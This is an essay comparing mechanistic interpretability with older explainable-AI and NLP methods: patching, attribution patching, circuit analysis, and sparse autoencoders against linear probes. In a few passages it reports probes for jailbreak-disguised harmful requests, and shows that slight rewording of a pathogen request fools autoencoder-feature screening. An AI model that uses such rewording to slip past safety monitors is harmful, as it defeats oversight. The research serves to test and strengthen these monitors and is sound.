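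In one example from Vig and colleagues, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13. To find out how much of this change passed through one neuron, they ran the model on the "nurse" sentence but gave the neuron its value from the "man" sentence. They called the result the indirect effect. For the direct effect, they ran the model on the "man" sentence while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

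They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and patching only 10 of them had as much effect as patching all 144. The most influential heads were in the middle layers. A model with random weights showed no such pattern, so the pattern must have come from training.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the same operation to test whether a model implements a particular algorithm. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm can solve the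 whole task by comparing the two words that differ, storing which is more general, and reversing the result if the sentences contain "not".

If BERT stores this intermediate result somewhere, it should be possible to move it. Geiger and colleagues copied the activations at one place in the network while BERT processed one example and inserted them at the same place while it processed another. They called this an interchange intervention. The swap should reverse BERT's answer if the two examples have opposite relations between their words, and leave it unchanged if they have the same relation.

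Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places in BERT and ran about seven million swaps at the most promising one, covering every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found four groups of examples, the largest containing 98, within which BERT's answers changed just as the algorithm predicted. They would have expected almost no groups larger than 20 by chance. They acknowledged that the result was only partial. But in the year that *Zoom In* came out, they were asking whether a network implements a particular algorithm and testing the answer by intervening on its internals. Defenders of mechanistic interpretability often say this combination makes their field different.

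### The three runs

The best-known version of patching came two years later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues wanted to find where a language model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model probably gets the answer wrong. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one layer and one position they restore the activations from the clean run and let the model continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations carried information that the model needed. Two subtractions summarize the results:

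total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one part restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues hadn't expected activations so early in the sentence to matter so much. They then changed weights in the middle layers so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

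Vig and colleagues had already used the same three runs. The clean run used their "man" sentence, the corrupted run used their "nurse" sentence, and the third run used the "nurse" sentence with one neuron set to its value from the "man" sentence. Meng and colleagues used noise instead of a changed word, applied the method to facts, and made a discovery with it. They cited Vig and colleagues when they introduced the method and didn't claim to have invented it. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers.

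The mistake about credit came later, in Neel Nanda's influential 2022 guide, which named the paper by Meng and colleagues as the source of activation patching. Nanda had probably not traced the citation back. He corrected this the following year in *Attribution Patching*, where he named the study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues as the earliest example he had seen and explained that he first came across the technique in the paper by Meng and colleagues. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) also cites Vig and colleagues for the technique.

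The vocabulary is still confusing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among the other names for activation patching. Mechanistic researchers didn't coin all of these. "Interchange intervention" came from Geiger and colleagues, and "causal tracing" from a paper that Nanda classed as not mechanistic in his guide. NLP researchers were already describing the operation in two different ways in 2020.

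Nanda tries to make the names useful by using "causal tracing" for restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and "resample ablation" for putting corrupted activations into a clean run. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a model answers correctly only if heads A and B both work. Restoring one head in a corrupted run does nothing, but corrupting one in a clean run destroys the answer. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one does no damage. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss an important head. The direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured already covered both directions, but Nanda explains much more clearly why both are necessary.

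The last step in this line of work was to patch a single connection. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component that uses it. In path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers choose which later components receive the new value, and the others receive the old one. Wang and colleagues described this as a generalization of the method of Vig and colleagues. Meng and colleagues had done something similar when they froze some layers to see whether an effect depended on them. Meng and colleagues credited the idea of path-specific effects to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

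### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Patching is slow because every component needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs. Nanda developed a shortcut, attribution patching, while working at Anthropic in early 2022, and published it the following year. It requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

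The method follows from a standard approximation. Let f(a) be the model's output, such as its score for the right answer, when one activation has the value a and the input is the corrupted one. Patching measures f(clean) − f(corrupted). Over a short distance, the change in a function is roughly its slope multiplied by the distance. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation:

f(clean) ≈ f(corrupted) + (clean − corrupted) × f′(corrupted)

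Subtracting f(corrupted) from both sides gives Nanda's formula:

effect of patching ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

If the activation is a list of numbers, one does this for each number and adds the results. The method is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the activations in the model.

Explainable AI researchers had long used a similar formula called gradient times input. It scores a pixel by multiplying its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. This is the same approximation with zero as the other value:

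f(x) − f(0) ≈ x × f′(x)

Gradient times input estimates how setting a pixel to zero would change a model's output. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation inside the network with its value on another text. In one variant, Nanda multiplies a head's attention weights by their gradients and describes the result as an approximation to zero ablation. This is gradient times input, applied to attention weights inside the network instead of pixels.

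The approximation can fail badly even in a small example. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 1), which stays at zero until the activation h reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate as h. The output is 0 in the corrupted run, where h is 0.5, and 2 in the clean run, where h is 3, so patching h changes the output by 2. The activations differ by 2.5, and the estimate depends on where we measure the gradient.

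| Method | Gradient | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Not needed | 2 |
| Estimate with the gradient from the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate with the gradient from the clean run | 1 | 2.5 |
| Estimate with the average gradient between the two | 0.8 | 2 |

At h = 0.5 the function is flat, so the first estimate misses the effect completely. At h = 3 the function is rising, but it was not rising all the way from 0.5, so the second estimate is too large. Averaging the gradient over the whole distance fixes both errors. The gradient is 0 for the first 0.5 of the distance and 1 for the remaining 2, so its average is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives exactly 2. This method always gives the right total if the averaging is fine enough, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. But it takes more computation, because the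 gradient has to be found at many points.

This averaging method is called integrated gradients, and Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published it in 2017 as a way to score inputs. They explained the problem with almost the same example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat after x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient gives x no credit for the change. Explainable AI researchers had described both the flaw and a remedy about six years before Nanda's post.

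Researchers had also applied attribution to the inside of networks. Chris Olah and colleagues did this for image classifiers in a 2018 article that Nanda cites. The same year, Kedar Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden neurons. In 2020 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou published Neuron Shapley, based on a method from game theory for dividing a reward among the members of a team. It scores a neuron by how much it adds to the network's performance, averaged over different combinations of the other neurons. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou used a sample.

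Nanda acknowledged much of this. He named integrated gradients as his favourite method of its kind and wrote that it "easily transfers to model internals". He claimed only that he hadn't found anyone using gradients to approximate patching. Meng and colleagues had already compared causal tracing with integrated gradients and reported that causal tracing was more informative. Nanda also called his method "attribution patching", and the word "attribution" makes the older literature easy to find, so the new name did little to hide the connection.

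Nanda also presented attribution patching as a way to find candidates and recommended checking them with real patching. He argued that, for this purpose, missing an important component is much worse than including an unimportant one. Real patching will show that an unimportant candidate has no effect, but a researcher will never test a component that scored zero. The zero in the table is an example of the more serious error. In his own tests, the estimates were good for the outputs of most attention heads and poor for larger changes, such as replacing everything that one layer passes to the next. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) later identified two ways attribution patching misses important components and modified the method to reduce these errors.

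Attribution patching is the critics' best example in this family of methods. The explainable AI literature already described its formula, its main weakness and a remedy, so a reader who knew the 2017 work would have expected the misleading zeros from the start. Its new contribution was using the formula as a fast substitute for a particular causal experiment, which was very useful because it made searching large models for important components practical.

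### Three kinds of attribution in one table

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that such overlaps are typical. It compares methods that score the features of an input, the examples in a model's training data, and the components of a model. Separate communities developed and named these methods, but Zhang and colleagues say they mostly use the same few techniques. The following table is a shortened version of theirs.

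| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one thing and measure the effect | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing, path patching |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use a gradient | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Follow a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
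| Fit a simple linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the middle column apply these ideas to training examples. Leave-one-out means retraining a model without one of its training examples and seeing what changes. Statisticians were doing this by 1982. Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets. GradDot compares the gradients for a training example and a test example, and TracIn adds up such comparisons over the course of training. Datamodels predict a model's output from a list of the examples in its training set. COAR, in the last column, scores each component and predicts the effect of ablating several by adding their scores.

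The first and third rows are good evidence for the claim that old methods have new names. A grey square and a patched neuron are different interventions, but in both cases the researcher changes one thing and attributes the difference in output to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, separates attribution methods, which measure the influence of individual inputs, from mechanistic ones, which look for the causal mechanisms between input and output. The work of Zhang and colleagues makes this boundary hard to maintain, because much of what mechanistic researchers do with patching is attribution to components.

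The parallel in the fourth row is weaker because the methods define "path" differently. In integrated gradients, the path is a series of intermediate values between two inputs, while in path patching it is a route through the network from one component to another. Attribution path patching estimates the effect of changing such a route, but it still uses the gradient at only one point, so it can fail in the same way as ordinary attribution patching. The real counterpart of integrated gradients would average the gradient between the corrupted and clean activations, as in the last row of the worked example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the different definitions and say the methods share only a high-level idea.

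Zhang and colleagues also discuss the objection that the three areas have different motivations and have benefited from developing separately. Someone who scores input features may want to compare the results with a model that is interpretable by design, while someone who scores components may want to compare them with methods for pruning networks. Zhang and colleagues reply that this doesn't rule out a common framework, which would help researchers borrow ideas. For example, their full table has no component methods that use second-order gradients (which measure how a gradient itself changes), although such methods exist for inputs and training data. Attribution patching supports their reply, because methods for input features already included a remedy for its main weakness.

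Another objection is that their categories leave things out. They concede this and give sparse autoencoders as an example. They also discuss Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument that communities attach their own meanings to shared terms, and conclude that the two arguments are compatible.

The omissions matter more to the dispute than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Everything in their table produces a score, and scores can show which components matter for an answer, but not what each one does or how they work together.

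### How components combine

Suppose two small networks each have two heads, A and B, and output 1 when everything works. In the first network, A sends a signal to B, and B produces the output. In the second, A and B don't communicate, but the output is 1 only if both contribute. Ablating either head reduces the output to 0 in both networks, so every head scores 1, even though the networks work differently. Path patching can distinguish them. If we corrupt only what B receives from A, the first network no longer outputs 1, but the second still does.

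Earlier researchers had also studied interactions. Vig and colleagues compared the effect of patching all the heads together with the sum of their separate effects. They concluded that the heads worked mostly independently, because the two figures differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%. Explainable AI researchers also had methods for measuring interactions between input features. These methods measure how far the whole effect differs from the sum of its parts, but they don't identify what one component passes to another.

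Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, are the best test of whether mechanistic research added this. Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* why the task takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, a page later, "Harry" again. At the start of the calculation, the activations at "Potter" represent only that word and its position, not that "Harry" came before it.

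The induction head can search for that information only after the first head has added it. Where it finds a match therefore depends on what the first head wrote, while the word it copies was already there.

Ablation could show that both heads matter, but this explanation also specifies what information one passes to the other. Researchers found it in 2021 by studying the weights of very small transformers with two attention layers and little else, not by patching. They analyzed separately the weights that determine where a head reads and those that determine what it copies, then worked out how one head's output affects where another reads. None of the methods in the table of attributions does this.

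According to Nanda, researchers had found induction heads in every model they had checked with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. The heads form during a short period of training in which the model's predictions improve unusually quickly. Saphra and Wiegreffe list precedents for much of what mechanistic researchers do, but name none for the explanation of how the two heads interact. They compare that explanation with a 2019 study by Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, which described heads individually.

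The explanation has gaps. Nanda counts the two heads as a complete circuit from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a stricter definition would also require explaining how the model recognizes that a text such as "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another B. Nanda accepts that the original account left out some details. Real induction heads often check several previous words instead of one, and some can match a word with its translation in another language.

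Wang and colleagues traced a longer chain in GPT-2 small. They started from the model's output on their sentences about Mary and John, used path patching to find the heads that affected it directly, and then looked for the heads that affected those. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads and follows a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and others use this information to stop the final heads from attending to "John", so the final heads copy "Mary". The circuit also includes induction heads, but in a different role, helping to signal that a name is repeated.

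In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a problem with scoring heads one at a time. When they ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally did very little took over, so an ablation score can make an important head look unnecessary. They compared this with the redundancy that Michel and colleagues had found in 2019. The general problem was familiar, but Wang and colleagues identified the particular heads that caused it. Their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests, and they didn't establish that it was the only circuit that could explain the behaviour.

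These results are good evidence that circuit research did more than rename ablation. Occlusion, gradient times input and Neuron Shapley could not have produced the explanation of induction heads, because they don't describe what components send to one another. The case for novelty is weaker when circuit research is compared with earlier NLP work. Geiger and colleagues were already testing whether a network follows an algorithm, and path patching directly extended work by Vig and colleagues. The main advance over Geiger's study was that circuit researchers didn't need to know the algorithm in advance. Geiger and colleagues wrote down a procedure and looked for one of its variables in BERT, whereas Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the procedure.

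The discovery of induction heads also doesn't show that research which identifies no mechanism is novel. Patching every head in a model and reporting the ten with the largest effects is what Vig and colleagues did in 2020, whatever the method is called.

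## Whether the standard of evidence is higher in practice

We need to look at what mechanistic researchers tested, and what they compared their results with, to tell whether they demand stricter evidence in practice and whether neglecting the older literature let known mistakes return.

### Selected examples and toy tasks

In February 2023, Stephen Casper wrote about renamed methods and also criticized how mechanistic researchers test their explanations. He thought that most interpretability researchers, including mechanistic ones, relied on intuition or on weak, ad hoc tests.

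One of Casper's complaints was about arguments that consist entirely of selected examples. In 2017, Olah and colleagues had popularized feature visualization, which generates an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The images at the top of their article are vivid and easy to describe. Casper, who often used the method himself, found typical images from a deep layer of a similar classifier much harder to make out. He admitted that he also put his best examples first, and he didn't mind this as a way to give readers some intuition.

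Selection is a bigger problem in a large network. Suppose a meaningless group of neurons has a one in a thousand chance of looking like a sensible circuit. Someone who looks through 100,000 such groups will find about a hundred that do. Casper pointed out that *Zoom In* did not correct for this, and wrote that this was "not an acceptable standard" for research meant to keep people safe.

Feature visualization also did worse than simply showing people real images that activate a neuron. In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues chose a neuron whose generated images seemed to show cats, foxes and the fronts of cars, and confirmed this by looking at real images that activated it. Casper asked why anyone shouldn't just use the real images. Borowski and colleagues had tested this in 2020 and found that people predicted neurons' responses better with real examples than with generated images.

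A reader replied that the 2017 article had already answered Casper's question. Several neurons can respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and generated images can show which part of the scene each neuron responds to. Casper agreed that generated images were a useful supplement but thought testing them on tasks from the start would have made the whole approach much stronger.

He also complained that researchers didn't explain how they chose the behaviours they studied. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a team got a clean result on the first task it tried or the twentieth. He also thought the field had failed to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

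One of Casper's examples undercuts the defence. Nanda had complained that academics judged explanations by whether people found them helpful, but when Elhage and colleagues tested their network with competing neurons in 2022, they measured how easily people could form hypotheses about a neuron from examples that activated it. Casper called this a textbook case of evaluation by intuition.

Casper did praise some of the studies that defenders cite most often. He said the study of curve detectors and Nanda's 2023 study of a network that does modular arithmetic left little room for plausible doubt. He also liked the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues, who reported that removing their circuit harmed the model's performance but that the circuit did not fully explain it. His critique suggests that the best mechanistic work met a high standard in 2023, but the field as a whole did not.

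### One network, many explanations

Even a thorough causal test may fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this by training networks small enough that they could list and test every possible explanation.

Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if it finds either.

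| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When different algorithms produce the same outputs, only the intermediate steps can show which one a network uses. Méloux and colleagues looked for those steps in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, using two strategies from mechanistic interpretability.

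In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a part of the network that can do the task by itself, then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues tested whether each candidate circuit still computed XOR after they deleted the rest of the network, and found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activations, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

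One neuron can have two interpretations that both match its activations on every input. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count activations above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if we count only those above 1.5, it computes whether both are. The number of possible combinations of interpretations grows quickly with the number of neurons.

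Geiger and colleagues used the algorithm-first strategy on BERT. Méloux and colleagues tried it with the two algorithms in the table. Both algorithms passed every activation-swapping test, and their variables could be matched to neurons in 159 different ways.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

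Méloux and colleagues think these explanations may still be useful, because people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses needs stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because many are about equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring an account of the parts an explanation leaves out, and testing each explanation in several ways.

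These networks are very different from language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The circuit test is also fairly weak, since it compares only final outputs and runs each circuit in isolation, which Casper had warned against. But the algorithm-first test intervenes on the network's internals, and it still couldn't distinguish between two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

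The result is most damaging to the goal of recovering a network's algorithm. The claim that a saliency map shows sensitivity is weaker and doesn't require a unique algorithm. Mechanistic researchers run stricter tests than earlier researchers did, but they also make much stronger claims, so the tests may still not be strict enough to support them.

### Sparse autoencoders against older methods

For a long time, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. In 2025, three groups published comparisons with simpler methods on tasks unrelated to reconstruction.

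In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They then tested how well different methods could detect the concepts from the activations of two Gemma 2 models and steer those models to include the concepts in their answers.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three with a harmonic mean:

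score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but points of 2, 2 and 0 give a score of 0. A method therefore can't score well by making a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
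| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Reading method from representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | not tested |

Taking the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept is about the simplest method possible, and it beat sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the best autoencoder feature for each concept, detection improved to roughly the level of counting words, but steering didn't improve.

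But the older methods weren't always better. The two gradient methods from explainable AI did worse than random guessing on detection, and linear probes did worse than autoencoders on steering. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks, steered much better than every other method that adds a direction, although prompting the model worked better still.

The results are also relevant to Yonatan Belinkov's complaint that the work on representation engineering had ignored better baselines. The method that work used to find directions did much worse than taking the difference between averages. The comparison may be a little unfair, because Wu and colleagues paired their texts at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had used matched prompts that differed in one respect.

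Sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their labels came from an automated process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues say this partly explains the poor results. To test this, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. With these labels, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in the original study, but prompting still worked better.

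This is a good reason to doubt the lowest scores in the table, but the two studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method handled them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between tags and features, so they tested concepts that the autoencoder already represented well. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Their result shows that some features control what a model writes, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for the concept someone needs.

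In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection and used many more kinds of data. They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed from another. They trained ordinary probes on a model's activations and compared them with probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features.

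To give the autoencoders a fair chance, the study also tested conditions in which a few meaningful features might help: very little training data, very few positive examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For most of these comparisons, it avoided picking winners after the fact by using separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then checking whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. On average, adding them did not improve the result in any of the conditions. In head-to-head comparisons, autoencoder probes won about 2.2% of the time.

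A feature that seemed to represent "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature tracked the English words more closely than the idea.

An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues traced at least part of the disagreement to a weak baseline. The Anthropic team gave both kinds of probe the highest value that each feature or raw activation reached anywhere in a text. This works poorly for raw activations, because single activations rarely mean anything in particular. Ordinary probes often look only at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the autoencoder probes access to the whole text, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary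 probes could also use the whole text, through a simple form of attention.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, tried to detect users who wanted a language model to help them do harm. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with known tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, then tested them on different datasets and new tricks. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on the new data, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

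An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features, scoring above 0.999 on the new data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about twenty features fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Autoencoders did help in one way. The team examined which features separated the two groups of requests and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed this before they trained their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. Smith and colleagues add that they could probably have found the problem in other ways, since Kantamneni and colleagues had used ordinary probes to find similar faults in datasets.

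### Would the older literature have helped?

These comparisons look like a good example of the harm that critics describe. Linear probes had been available since 2016, but after the wave of research on sparse autoencoders began in autumn 2023, more than a year passed before anyone compared the two on a large scale. Smith and colleagues suspect that the community invested too much in autoencoders.

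But mechanistic researchers already knew about probes, so they didn't need to discover an old paper to think of the comparison. The Anthropic team that detected hidden behaviour in code-writing models in 2024 did so with linear probes. Nanda co-wrote a 2023 paper on probing with small numbers of neurons and was senior author on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

They put off the comparison with probes for a different reason. Autoencoders were attractive because nobody had to choose the concepts first, so the comparison could seem irrelevant. Smith and colleagues came to think that a method that promised so much should also let people do something new in the short term, and that measuring it on an ordinary task was the best available check.

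The older literature could still have led mechanistic researchers to ask for a strong baseline in 2023. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had shown in 2019 that a high score means little without a suitable comparison, and NLP researchers had been testing sparse versions of word vectors on practical tasks for years. However, the baseline in the Anthropic study was weak because of the way transformers store information, which mechanistic researchers understood better than most.

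The usual reply to critics is that the field found and published these failures itself, which is largely true. Mechanistic researchers wrote two of the three studies. Smith and colleagues released results they didn't consider suitable for a paper in case others might benefit, and announced that their team would make autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues had posted more favourable results a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they say their conclusions had become "substantially more negative".

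The remaining study, *AxBench*, came from a Stanford team that included Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, who are best known for research on language. The paper's related-work section covers both literatures. So it is fairer to say that people from both communities corrected the field.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers also corrected their mistakes faster than NLP researchers had. About three years passed between the paper that named probes and the control tasks that exposed one of their main weaknesses, while less than a year and a half passed between the first large autoencoder results and these comparisons. A critic can answer that interpretability researchers should have been faster, since they could read about the NLP researchers' mistakes. The delay therefore supports a modest version of the complaint. Better knowledge of the older work would probably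 have led to the comparisons sooner, but there is no good evidence that it would have prevented the investment in autoencoders.

### Old errors in new methods

Tests on random networks provide stronger evidence that known errors recurred. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a convincing explanation in one can find explanations that aren't there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately had not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. The paper describes a similar result in which a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive,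 because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives.

Explainable AI researchers showed in 2018 that saliency maps can still look reasonable after a network's weights are randomized. NLP researchers reported similar problems with probes in 2018 and 2019. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also produce apparently interpretable features from random transformers, and other researchers found similar problems in circuit discovery and in tests of causal abstraction.

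Comparing results with those from a random network takes little effort and would have exposed much of this earlier. Vig and colleagues included such a comparison in their 2020 study of gender bias. The repeated failure to make it is therefore good evidence for the critics, although it doesn't show that all the affected results are wrong. A trained network may give much clearer features than a random one, and the comparison measures that difference.

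Another old problem is that small changes to an input can produce very different explanations. Researchers had shown this for saliency maps by 2019. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports the same problem in sparse autoencoders and in transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate one step of a model's computation. In its opening example, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen describe dangerous cultures. After a slight change of wording, they describe workplace culture, so a person relying on those features to screen requests would let this one through.

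One test of an autoencoder's stability compares the 20 most active features before and after a sentence is reworded. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so lists that share 16 features score 16/24, or 0.67. In GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 shared features. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 shared features. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B were much more stable, averaging 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for whole-sentence rewording.

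Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how closely the autoencoders matched the model under rewording, using methods that can prove a limit on the error. They reduced that limit by about 90% with a different kind of training, but could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. Their work is a useful warning against basing a safety judgement on a list of features, but it is weaker evidence that the features misdescribe the model.

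### What causal tests can establish

The defence of mechanistic interpretability depends heavily on intervention, and several recent papers examine how much an intervention can prove. Suppose a researcher patches one direction in a model's activations and the answer changes as expected. The model may normally use that direction to produce the answer, or the patch may instead have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the second case can happen, so a patch can have the expected effect even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

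Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that would rule out such alternatives, as economists do when they make causal claims. They checked ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight of the ten, the researchers relied at least partly on a good test score as if it showed their explanation was right. The other two papers were about how such tests fail.

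This doesn't show that mechanistic researchers are less careful than others. The sample is small, Lin and Liu chose it deliberately, and it includes people from the NLP tradition, such as Geiger. A larger check of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and its two readers agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Requiring a separate section is also strict, since researchers can state an assumption anywhere in a paper. Most importantly, Lin and Liu didn't apply the same test to older explainable AI papers, which might have done worse.

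*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps between an observation and a claim about a mechanism. It uses an experiment on zebra finches to show how hard it is to work out what a part does from knowing that it matters. When neuroscientists temporarily silenced one region of the brain, the birds immediately sang worse. When they destroyed the region, the birds recovered. Suddenly silencing the region had disturbed other parts of the brain that could work without it once they had time to adjust. Language models can compensate in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues removed some attention heads, other heads took over. In both cases, the size of the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the missing part normally did.

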